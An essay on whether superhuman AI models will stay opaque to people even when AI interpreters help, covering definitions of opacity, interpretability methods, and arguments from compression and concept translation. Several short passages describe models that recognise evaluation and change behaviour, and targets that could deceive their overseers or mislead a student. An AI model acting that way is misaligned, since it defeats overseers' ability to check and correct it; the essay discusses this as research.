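# Whether superhuman AI will stay opaque to humans even when AI helps to interpret it

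## What it means for a system to be opaque, and to whom

Opacity in artificial intelligence is a lack of knowledge about how a system arrives at its outputs. Today's leading AI systems are all opaque to some degree because they are neural networks, large mathematical functions that a training procedure shapes from examples, without a programmer writing the rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to look into such networks, observes that developers choose how a model learns but not what it ends up learning.

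A superhuman model, meaning one that outperforms the best people, might compute in ways that no person can follow. But people might get help from an AI interpreter, an AI system that explains or audits another one (the target model). That help might let them understand the target model, or it might only give them a plausible story about it. Which of these happens depends partly on facts about networks and partly on what "opaque" means, and two people can agree on every fact about a network but disagree on what "opaque" means.

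### Weights and activations

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the final outputs. After training, the weights usually stay fixed.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes a chatbot's activations as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every question, activations differ with every question and every word of it.

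The developer of a neural network can print any weight and record any activation. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that code and mathematics specify a neural network completely, whereas chemists have no such complete specification of a molecule. The network is opaque because the mathematics is so complicated, with up to trillions of weights inside deeply nested functions. A person reading a trillion weights at one per second would need about 32,000 years and would learn very little about how the network works.

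### Humphreys's two definitions

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) gave two definitions of opacity that much of the later literature starts from. A process is opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know at t every "epistemically relevant" element of it, roughly every part that matters for explaining or justifying the result. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements.

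Let E be the set of relevant elements of a process, and K(X, t) the set of things X knows at time t. The process is opaque to X at t when E is not contained in K(X, t). It is essentially opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for E to be contained in K(X, t) at any t.

A French novel is opaque to someone who has never studied French, but a few years of lessons would fix that. This is called relative opacity, because better tools, more time or training could remove it. Essential opacity cannot be overcome by an agent of a given kind.

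Both definitions mention an agent, so a network is opaque only relative to some agent. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, stresses this when applying Humphreys's definitions to machine learning, and also tries to specify which elements are relevant. Humphreys had left that fairly open, remarking that one reader of a mathematical proof needs a step that another finds trivial. On Zednik's reading, an element is something like a step between input and output, and it is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain what the system did. Different people then need different elements. With a system that scores loan applications, a bank teller has to know what format the date of birth goes in, a regulator has to know whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk, and an engineer has to know which internal variables produce the score. Even the engineer may learn more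 from high-level patterns than from individual weights.

Whether a system is opaque depends on which of its steps count as relevant. If every multiplication counts, then any large network is essentially opaque to every human, and so is a weather forecast. That is true but not very interesting. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, with no obvious way to find the temperature or the turbulence in it. Temperature leaves out nearly everything about the molecules, but you can use it to tell how close the water is to boiling.

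A lossy explanation, one that leaves out some of what determines a system's behaviour, can be very good, depending on what it leaves out. Physicists had the concept of temperature before anyone simulated a glass of water, but Humphreys points out that some simulations produce large-scale patterns for which people have to come up with new descriptions. Neural networks may do this too. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, and they say that researchers have barely studied concepts that lack one. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies Humphreys's stronger definition of opacity to deep networks, allows that some of their internal representations may track real features of the world that people cannot interpret.

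### Which agent counts

In the second definition, Humphreys uses "impossible" to mean impossible in practice. He accepts that a simulation would stop being opaque if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now need a computer. Zednik likewise holds that what an agent can know depends on its time, money and computing power, so better techniques would let it know more, though some systems may stay opaque even under the best ones.

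But if tools count, we have to say which tools X has. A person with pencil and paper can follow almost nothing that a large network does. With software that sorts, searches and plots the activations, the same person can follow somewhat more. With an AI interpreter, it becomes unclear whether X is the person, the AI, or the two together.

Suppose the interpreter grasps every relevant element of the target model. The model is then not opaque to the person and the interpreter taken together. Whether it is opaque to the person alone depends on how much of the interpreter's understanding the person gains. Someone who can use the interpreter's explanation to predict what the model will do next has learned something about the model, whereas someone told only "it's fine" has learned the interpreter's verdict. Counting the pair as one agent might be good enough for catching a dangerous model, but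 it is the wrong way to count if the question is whether humans still understand the systems around them.

Humphreys used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the general problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. The problem arises in what Humphreys calls the hybrid scenario, where machines do part of the science and humans have to deal with the results. In a fully automated scenario, by contrast, nothing has to be adapted to human minds. AI interpreters belong to the hybrid scenario because a person has to be able to read what they produce.

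Large scientific collaborations are opaque in a similar way, since they already produce results that no single member understands from end to end. Humphreys grants the parallel but thinks the source of the opacity is very different. This seems right, because when scientists divide up the work, someone normally understands each piece. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that essentially opaque AI challenges the widely accepted account of how scientists rely on one another.

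People also complain of opacity when someone is withholding an explanation. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, sorts cases by who lacks the explanation. If a bank rejects your credit card application and could find out why but doesn't tell you, the opacity is "shallow", and a disclosure law would fix it. If the bank's own analysts don't know what the system does, it is "standard" black-box opacity, and only research could fix it. If the analysts could not possibly know, it is "deep" opacity. Disclosure would not help in the last two cases. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about training: people with full access to the learning mechanism still cannot say how the network learned what it did. The dispute about superhuman models is whether their opacity will be standard or deep in Müller's sense.

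### Comprehending, verifying and trusting

Suppose a patient takes a pill for high blood pressure without knowing how it works. The patient takes it because a doctor prescribed it and a regulator approved it. The regulator approved it because people given the pill in a trial had fewer strokes than people given a placebo. A pharmacologist knows which receptor the drug blocks and why blocking it relaxes the arteries.

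The pharmacologist has comprehension, which means understanding why a system behaves as it does well enough to predict its behavior in new cases. The regulator has verification, which means establishing that a claim about a system is true, with or without comprehension. The patient has trust, which means being willing to rely on the pill and on what other people say about it.

Evidence that a drug works, knowledge of how it works, and a patient's trust in it can easily exist without one another. A trial of a pill to prevent strokes would have the same result even if nobody had heard of the receptor the pill acts on. A pharmacologist could be right about the receptor and wrong that the pill prevents strokes. And a patient would take the pill just as willingly if the manufacturer had faked the data.

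The regulator's method has a well-known limit, since a trial supports claims only about people like those enrolled in it. The same limit applies when AI developers estimate a model's behaviour by running it on randomly chosen inputs (sampling). If the inputs in use differ from those in the test (distribution shift), the estimate may no longer hold. Comprehension is most useful in such cases. A pharmacologist who knows where else in the body the receptor occurs can predict trouble in kinds of patients that no trial has enrolled. Models also raise a problem that drugs don't. Barez and colleagues describe models that recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour accordingly.

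Philosophers of science disagree about how much comprehension well-founded trust requires. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, think it may require none, since scientists can have good reason to trust microscopes without knowing how they work. They draw on computational reliabilism, which holds that researchers can justifiably believe an algorithm's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. But they think astronomers should trust opaque machine learning only where other methods provide independent checks. Nguyen describes the opposite tradition, in which engineers rely on a rocket because they understand the physics that predicts its path. In Nguyen's account, modern AI came to perform well before people understood why, and much of that understanding is still missing.

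Even if an AI interpreter reports that the target model has no hidden aims, the model remains opaque to a person who can neither follow the explanation nor check the report. That person can only take the report on trust, as a patient might take a doctor's diagnosis.

### What interpretability researchers do

Interpretability is the attempt to understand a model from its weights and activations. Barez and colleagues argue that it matters because two models can give identical outputs in every test while computing them in different ways, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that fails later. An explanation therefore has to do more than fit the outputs. Its faithfulness is how well it matches the computation that produced the behaviour.

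A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

*Sparse autoencoders* address the problem that single units in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes reading them one by one hopeless. Researchers train a second, simpler network to rewrite each list of activations h as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where D holds the dictionary entries and z gives the amount of each, with nearly all the amounts at zero. The entries, known as features, often correspond to something recognisable, and a person or a language model can label one by looking at the inputs that activate it. The match is only approximate, and the explanation omits whatever the sum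 fails to reproduce. Barez and colleagues also warn that many of the features may play no causal role in the model.

A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching a component off, or pasting in activations from a different input, and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Even a circuit that passes may be only one of several mechanisms behind the behaviour.

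Large models have too many features and circuits for people to inspect by hand, so researchers have started using AI to interpret them. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, for instance, turn activations directly into English text, though Anthropic warns that the text can be wrong.

### Narrowly and broadly superhuman

A *narrowly* superhuman model outperforms the best people in one domain. The standard example is AlphaGo, the program that beat a top-ranked player at the board game Go in 2016. A *broadly* superhuman model would outperform the best people in nearly all domains. General-purpose models don't fit either category well because their abilities are "jagged", as Nguyen and others put it. Such models have solved research-level mathematics problems but have also wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9.

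The distinction matters because evidence about one kind may not apply to the other. When a Go program plays a move that people don't understand, they can still see who wins, and they can study the program with independent tools and advisers. With a broadly superhuman model, people might be unable to judge the results, and the only interpreter capable enough to help might be another model that they understand no better.

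### Four views and five questions

There are roughly four views on this question. Some people expect AI interpreters to enable humans to understand what models compute. Others think any explanation of superhuman cognition short enough for a human must either leave out something important or be taken on trust. A third group thinks a good track record can replace understanding, as it does for patients who accept treatments they don't understand. A fourth hopes for algorithms that could verify a model even though no human understands it.

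Some of this disagreement is about what people ought to want. But much of it comes down to five questions of fact:

1. How well do AI interpreters explain the models that exist today?
2. As models become more capable, do their internal concepts become more like human ones or less?
3. Can people learn what a superhuman model has worked out for itself?
4. How far can people get by checking a result they do not understand, as they do with proofs that a computer has verified?
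5. Can a weaker model that people already trust vouch for a stronger interpreter that they don't?

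## The view that AI interpreters can close the gap

AI interpreters can make superhuman models understandable only if an AI can work out what the target model is doing and a person can then learn it from the AI. There is one main argument that an AI could do the first, and three that a person could do the second.

### The argument from relative opacity

Opacity depends on who is trying to understand the network, so one that no human understands today may be understandable to an AI that reads faster, remembers more and can run thousands of experiments overnight. Interpreters should also keep improving, because the advances that make the next target model more capable can be used to build the next interpreter.

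OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* makes an early version of this argument. OpenAI had its model GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons (single units) in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Most of the descriptions were poor, and people wrote better ones. But more capable models wrote better descriptions on average, and OpenAI expected the trend to continue. In a 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Jacob Steinhardt reported that even small models could now describe neurons about as well as people.

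Eric Ho makes a broader case in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025). Ho runs Goodfire, which sells interpretability, and so has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Ho points out that researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat an experiment as often as their budget allows, whereas biologists have to work with imperfect measurements. Networks also seem to be more orderly than their size suggests. Goodfire could read a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and other researchers found language models that arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotating it. Ho guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full time, so there may be plenty of easy progress left. But Ho admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

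Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* is less optimistic about the same research. It describes features that seemed precise at first but turned out to be vague. For example, a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

The most doubtful step in the argument is that interpreters will improve fast enough. If they improve more slowly than target models become harder to interpret, the gap grows even though each interpreter is better than the last. OpenAI's method, for example, worked worse on larger models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats as an open question whether AI can speed up alignment work as much as it speeds up the building of its own successors.

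*Prospects for Alignment Automation* gives a hopeful answer for interpretability, provided a computer can check the progress automatically. This condition seems important because developers can train an AI to get better at almost anything they can score easily. They can score a description of a neuron by testing whether it predicts when the neuron will be active. It is much less clear how they would score an explanation of how a model decides which scientific theories are promising.

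An optimist could reply that the target model may be its own best interpreter, since a model that interprets itself can't fall behind its target. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to answer questions about what a target model's features represent and which parts of the input and the network affect its output. They found evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model is better than other models at explaining itself. But people would then be relying on the model they wanted to check. A reader's comment on *Oversight Assistants*, which proposes training separate models to do the explaining, warns that even a separate overseer has this problem to some degree, because a more capable target might learn to deceive it.

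### From an AI's understanding to a person's

An AI interpreter that understands the target model does not improve a person's understanding of that model until the interpreter teaches that person. The optimist's opening point, that opacity depends on the agent, therefore counts against the optimist.

The roboticist Hod Lipson told Scientific American that the teaching might fail. Lipson thought that aliens whose eyes had receptors for a fourth primary colour would find it very hard to explain to us how the world looks to them. Eventually, Lipson said, a computer explaining itself to us would be "like explaining Shakespeare to a dog".

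The comparison with dogs is more worrying than the one with bees. People can't see ultraviolet light as bees do, but biologists can photograph the ultraviolet patterns on petals and predict which flowers a bee will visit. They can understand the bee's choices without knowing what ultraviolet looks like to it. A dog is in a much worse position because it has no language in which anyone could explain *Hamlet* to it. Whether AI interpreters can close the gap therefore depends largely on whether people trying to understand superhuman models are more like the biologists or the dog.

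Even if people can learn what the interpreter has found, the interpreter has to explain it in a form that suits them. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes an automated search for statistical models that are easy for *AI systems* to read. Language models also did the readability testing, and by the paper's own account it is unclear how well such tests measure what humans find readable. "Interpretability" scores could therefore rise for years without people understanding any more than before.

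*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training an assistant to understand a given model, but making it pass what it learns through a "communication bottleneck", a narrow channel that people can inspect. The channel might carry a short list of features, or perhaps logical formulas, which can express how ideas combine. This would at least stop the assistant from giving answers that rest on something nobody can look at. But the method works only if everything that matters about the target model fits through the channel.

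### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that people could understand superhuman AI. They set four conditions for explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that looks inside a network for the causes of its behaviour.

An explanation must be *model-level*, explaining the network itself and not the larger product around it, with its search tools and prompts. It must be *ontic*, referring only to things that exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation fails because there is no aether. An explanation must also be *causal-mechanistic*, tracing the causes step by step without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers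 to real atoms but gives no steps, and the link between ice cream sales and shark attacks is only a correlation. The last requirement is that an explanation be *falsifiable*, so that some experiment could show it to be wrong.

They also define faithfulness precisely. If the explanation implies intermediate values s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, these should closely match the network's activations x₁, x₂, x₃ at each layer.

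Humans may already understand some of the concepts a machine uses, and may be able to learn some of the others with effort and good teaching. *Alien concepts* are those that matter to the machine's computation but that nobody could ever translate for humans. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that, roughly, alien concepts don't matter much. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable intelligence, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it.

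Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form. If researchers could make no sense of most of a model's concepts, they could not say what its mechanisms were, and it is hard to see how they would get any further. This argument is convincing about explaining whole models to humans, but less convincing about the field's other possible uses. Researchers might find a comprehensible circuit behind one dangerous behaviour in a model they otherwise couldn't understand, and AI interpreters could go on studying mechanisms that people can't follow.

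They say they offer no argument that the conjecture is true, but their account of how networks generalise, or do well on inputs that were not in their training data, suggests one. A network trained on randomised data can only memorise it, whereas a network that generalises must have found regularities in its data. Regularities make short explanations possible, just as someone who knows the equation for a pendulum can throw away a long table of its positions and calculate them from the equation instead.

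But "short" here means short compared with the data. A model with a trillion weights, compressed a thousandfold, would still contain a billion numbers, which would take 32 years to read at one per second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compression alone doesn't bring understanding, since a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original.

The strong principle also assumes generous conditions for understanding these intelligences: enough time, memory devices, cognitive tools and "good, concise explanations". Much of the sceptic's doubt is about whether such explanations exist. And the principle covers only intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which nobody has defined. The principle is true by definition if that class just means whatever people can understand; if it means more, someone has to show that people can understand everything in it. Ayonrinde and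 Jaburi leave this to future work, but they hope for a result like the one in computer science that any universal computer can simulate any other.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The hope that AI interpreters can close the gap comes from David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length, he argues that people can explain anything that anyone can explain. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as we already do with pencil and paper. If they lack something no computer could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and Deutsch thinks believing that is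 no better than believing in the supernatural.

Deutsch expanded on the argument in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He argued that a brain can run any program, given enough time and memory. If feeling love, say, or having a certain kind of mathematical insight required special hardware that some people were born without, that hardware would itself be a kind of computer, exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals and give those people the missing ability.

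The second half of the dilemma looks weaker than the first. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural, and something natural might be beyond us in the same way. Deutsch answers that humans crossed a threshold that other animals did not, becoming general-purpose explainers in a single jump, and that there is no further threshold. But in the book he presents the single jump as a tentative assumption. He allows that there could be other levels of universality and says only that no plausible argument for them has turned up.

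Readers in the online discussion also objected that being able to compute something is not the same as understanding it. One of them wrote that a person with an endless notebook and unlimited time could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and have no grasp of the result. Another reader answered that Deutsch never equates the two. That seems to be a fair reading of Deutsch, but it creates two problems for his view. The proof that computers are universal no longer proves that explainers are, and we can't look for counterexamples by introspection, because nobody can think of a concept that people cannot think of. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* concludes that the vision is delusional.

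### In principle and within a lifetime

Even if Deutsch is right that no concept is inherently beyond human understanding, a person may not live long enough to learn a particular one. A model that took 500 years of study to understand would be essentially opaque, in Humphreys's practical sense, to every human who has ever lived. It would also satisfy the strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which allows people sufficient time. The two positions are therefore compatible, and people who seem to disagree about whether superhuman models are "understandable" may only disagree about how much study time to allow.

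The philosophers Beisbart and Räz, whom Doboszewski and Elder quote, say that humans cannot follow a deep network's computations "within reasonable time". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) likewise describes people who are competent to understand a system in principle but can't in practice, because it has too many nodes and weights for anyone to go through.

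Patel put a version of this to Deutsch. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked whether they could really explain quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, barring brain damage, because what they lack is "software", meaning knowledge and culture. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. This defends universality well, but it does so by accepting that someone can be capable of understanding a thing and never come to understand it, which would be little comfort to people living among superhuman models.

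The other reply is to speed people up. Deutsch expects that we could use the technology behind a faster mind to make our own thinking just as fast, but Patel doubts that anyone could expand human memory and speed so easily. If the extra hardware stays outside the head, the understanding may belong to the person and the machine together, as one reader of the Deutsch passages objected. If it merges with the brain, the enhanced person may well understand the model, but might be no more able to explain it to others than an engineer could explain semiconductor physics to a kindergartner.

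A more modest answer is that most people, like Zednik's bank teller, need only a few of the elements, and with a good teacher they can learn those much faster than by studying alone.

### Explanation through dialogue

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that language models explain themselves as a tutor would, skipping what the user knows, slowing down where the user is lost and going deeper only where the user asks. The model would hold a long conversation, keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and offer help without waiting for the right question. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine the network's internals themselves.

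One of their imagined cases is a version of the chess program AlphaZero that can talk and uses a strategic concept no human has. It finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, so it sets puzzles slightly beyond what the player can do alone, answers questions about them, and moves on to harder ones. It might also teach the player a new word for the concept so that the two can discuss it.

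Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, wants something similar for experts in other fields. For instance, a doctor who doesn't know how neural networks work could ask why a model behaved as it did, get an answer in medical terms and tell the system what to correct.

The most doubtful step is the assumption that someone who understands the pieces will understand the whole. A person could understand the answer to every question they ask and still miss a danger that arises from how two pieces interact, or one they never thought to ask about. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may sacrifice completeness, and recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work. However, people regularly understand things too big to hold in mind at once by naming groups of parts. A doctor, for example, can think about the liver without thinking about its cells.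 If an AI interpreter can find groupings as good as that one, a person may need to understand very few of the individual pieces.

The method also depends on a cooperative teacher. A deceptive model could use its knowledge of what the student misunderstands to mislead the student more effectively. Kim and colleagues suggest questioning the model while researchers switch parts of it off or amplify its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. Lying would then be harder because the model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see happening inside it, but they would catch it only if it slipped up.

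An honest model might not know the answer. Kim and colleagues say that models have little insight into why they do well at some tasks and badly at others, just as native speakers of a language often can't state its grammar. They hope the person and the model could work out the reasons together. The privileged access reported in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* suggests that developers can also train some of this insight into a model, at least for narrow questions about its features and inputs.

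Kim and colleagues propose a good test of whether the teaching has worked. After the lessons, the student sees a new case and guesses whether the concept applies. For example, the student might guess whether the model would count a chess position as an example of its new strategy. Researchers then compare the guess with the model's answer, so a student who merely likes the explanation will do badly.

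Running this test on people is slow and expensive, and every student's conversation goes differently. So Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human students while researchers develop the method. They still rightly want the final measure to be how well real people do, because a language model might easily learn the concept from an explanation that no human student understands.

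## The view that explanations of superhuman cognition must lose information

Even a perfect explainer can only teach people what they are able to understand. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for some decisions of a superhuman model, no explanation will be both completely accurate and simple enough for a person to follow.

### Explaining as compression

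Yampolskiy's example is a lender whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant to accept or reject mortgage applications. The lender could explain a rejection by handing over all hundred facts and every weight in the network. That would be accurate, but it would just be a copy of the network, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. Or it could name the two most important facts, such as income and debts. The applicant can follow that, but the other 98 facts also contributed, and a network that used only two might have decided differently.

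Yampolskiy generalises this by comparing explanation with lossless compression, which lets you restore a file exactly. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No lossless compression program can shorten every file, because there are 2^N files of N bits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. If a program shortened all the N-bit files, at least two would share a compressed version, and nobody could tell which one to restore. Yampolskiy concludes that, similarly, some decisions have no simpler explanation that is fully accurate.

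An AI could limit itself to decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy objects that these would not always be the best decisions, which might itself be dangerous.

He also thinks that giving the explanation to another AI doesn't help. Engineers could copy the network's weights into the second AI, but it would then have just as much trouble explaining its decisions. Any shorter explanation would be as inaccurate for the AI as for us. He seems right that no reader can recover information an explanation leaves out. But he seems wrong about what an AI can comprehend, because an AI interpreter may be able to use an explanation as large as the model itself. The interpreter still can't pass all of that explanation on to a person.

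Yampolskiy also argues from the limits of human minds. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine could hold a trillion. He guesses that nobody could grasp a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. He also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some true mathematical statements have no proof. If explaining a decision is like proving a statement, some decisions have no explanation.

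Gödel's theorem doesn't show that explanations of superhuman cognition must lose information. An AI's decision is the result of a finite computation, so a full record of that computation always explains why the AI made the decision, even if the record is far too long to read. The theorem could at most stop us from explaining why a decision was *right*.

### A random table and the parity function

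The compression argument shows that some things have no short description, but AI models may not be among them. Suppose a system takes 20 yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no output. A table with one row for each of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations of inputs describes everything the system does. The table holds about as much data as 20,000 words of plain text.

Suppose someone fills in the output column by tossing a coin for each row. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses a counting argument that applies here. There are 2^1,048,576 possible tables but at most 2^(k+1) − 1 descriptions of k bits or fewer, and each description fits at most one table. So fewer than one table in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than the table itself. A page of English is about 24,000 bits, and the chance that a page could describe a random table exactly is less than 1 in 10^308,000.

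Allowing some errors doesn't help much. By the same kind of counting, any one-page description of a random table will almost certainly get at least 40% of the rows wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Rao also claims that any description even slightly shorter than a random table will be wrong on at least a quarter of it. That can't be right, because you could list 60% of the rows, guess the rest and be wrong on only about 20%. Rao's proof works only for descriptions up to about 18% of the table's length, which for this table is still almost 4,000 words.

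Now suppose the output is "yes" whenever an odd number of the inputs are "yes", a rule mathematicians call the parity function. Its table also has 1,048,576 rows, half of them "yes". Someone scrolling through it might easily take it for noise, but one sentence describes it without any errors.

The mortgage example leaves out another option, which is to state the rule the network computes. If a lender's network computed parity, naming the two most important inputs would be useless, because every input matters equally and you can know 19 of them and still have no idea of the output. Printing all the weights would be accurate but unreadable. Stating the parity rule would account for every input and be easy to understand.

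Rao's main theorem is a general version of the compression argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation g is significantly simpler than f, meaning that K(g) < K(f) − c for some constant c, then g and f must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, which contradicts the definition of K(f).

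But the theorem compares the explanation with the *shortest* program, and the network may be much longer than that. A billion-weight network that computes parity has the same tiny Kolmogorov complexity as a one-line program that does so. You could explain what it computes in a millionth of its size and lose nothing. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so we can't just measure how much shorter a given network could be.

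The same caution applies to Rao's results about smooth functions, whose outputs change only gradually as the inputs change. You can describe such a function by dividing the possible inputs into small cells and listing a value for each. With ten steps per input, two inputs need 100 cells and a hundred inputs need 10^100. This method is impractical for large models, but some smooth functions with many inputs have much shorter descriptions. For example, the average of a hundred numbers is a smooth function that you can describe in a few words.

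Trained networks are somewhere between parity, which has a short description, and a record of coin tosses, which usually has none shorter than itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network must find regularities to generalise, which is a good reason to think that much of what it does has a shorter description. But language models have also memorised many facts that follow no rule, such as birthdays and football scores. A short explanation can't include all of these facts, though people who ask how a model works rarely want them.

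Even a very simple network can contain some of this patternless material. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes an attempt to prove how accurately small networks pick the largest of several numbers. The more the researchers understood about the mechanism, the shorter they could make the proofs. But the networks also departed from the mechanism in small, unstructured ways. These errors compounded and were a key obstacle to shortening the proofs further.

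### Concepts that do not translate

The sentence about parity is short only for people who know what an odd number is, and anyone else would need a lesson first. Kolmogorov complexity similarly depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, and Rao treats this constant as negligible for complex functions. For a person, the equivalent of that program might be a physics degree, or something nobody could learn.

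Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that an AI's thoughts can't be translated well into human terms, because he thinks AIs don't build them from the concepts we use. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to think advanced AI will kill everyone, he gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. He thinks that even if we could see past its weights, what we found would very likely be too alien to turn into comprehensible human thinking. If he is right, a short explanation might be no better than a long one.

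The same list gives the example of showing the correct design for an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they didn't know. This illustrates well how someone could read a superhuman model's plan and have no idea what it would do, but it doesn't show that they could never understand it. A patient teacher with a pump could have shown people in the thirteenth century that air heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, and the design would have begun to make sense.

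Yudkowsky gives no measurements to support his claim about alien concepts, but researchers can test it by comparing the concepts of more and less capable models.

People in the thirteenth century had the same kind of brain as we do, but Conitzer considers a much larger gap between minds in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Nobody can give an example of an idea that humans couldn't think of, so Conitzer writes the memoirs of imaginary humans who serve ants.

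In one memoir, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm them, drop them next to the colonies and spear them. The ants would think this worse than having no humans at all, but they have no concept of an anteater farm, and nobody could explain it to them even afterwards. In another, the humans are only allowed to give the ants information. They can usually tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. In a third, the humans are only allowed to do things that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. Yampolskiy has much the same worry about AIs that stick to decisions they can explain.

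The chapter is mainly about how to instruct a superintelligent AI, and Conitzer assumes a gap of this size without trying to prove it. He considers the reply that AI may not get much further than us, so that a talented person could almost reach its level on any one topic after a lifetime of study. He doubts that humans are near the limit of intelligence, given how recently we appeared. He finds it more plausible that language and culture let us keep learning, which is close to Deutsch's view, but he sees no reason to be confident that we can understand everything important. As some evidence that we can't, he points out that physicists still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century.

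Quantum physics seems like better evidence for the optimists. Physicists may be unable to picture what an electron is doing, but they can predict the results of new experiments extremely well and design transistors. In this they are like the biologists who study bees, and unlike ants, which can't do anything similar with a fungus.

### Short explanations that are hard to check

Even if an explanation is short and uses only familiar concepts, people must still check whether it is true. Suppose an AI interpreter reports that a table with 1,048,576 rows is the parity function, and a person checks 300 rows at random. If 1% of the rows are wrong, the person has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). If only one row is wrong, the person has a 99.97% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of finding that row by sampling would require checking 95% of the table, or almost a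 million rows.

"Parity, except in row 733,201" is a complete and accurate description, and naming the row adds only about 20 bits. The problem here is finding the exception, or being sure that there isn't one, rather than compression.

A computer could easily check a million rows, but each extra yes-or-no input doubles the number. If the hundred facts about a mortgage applicant were all yes-or-no answers, the table would have about 10^30 rows, and a computer checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

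There might be a cleverer method than trying every row. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied whether there is one for checking "sufficient reasons", which are sets of facts that settle a decision whatever the other facts are. For example, having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points might be enough for a journal's AI to reject a paper. A computer can quickly check such a reason for a decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions, or a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs.

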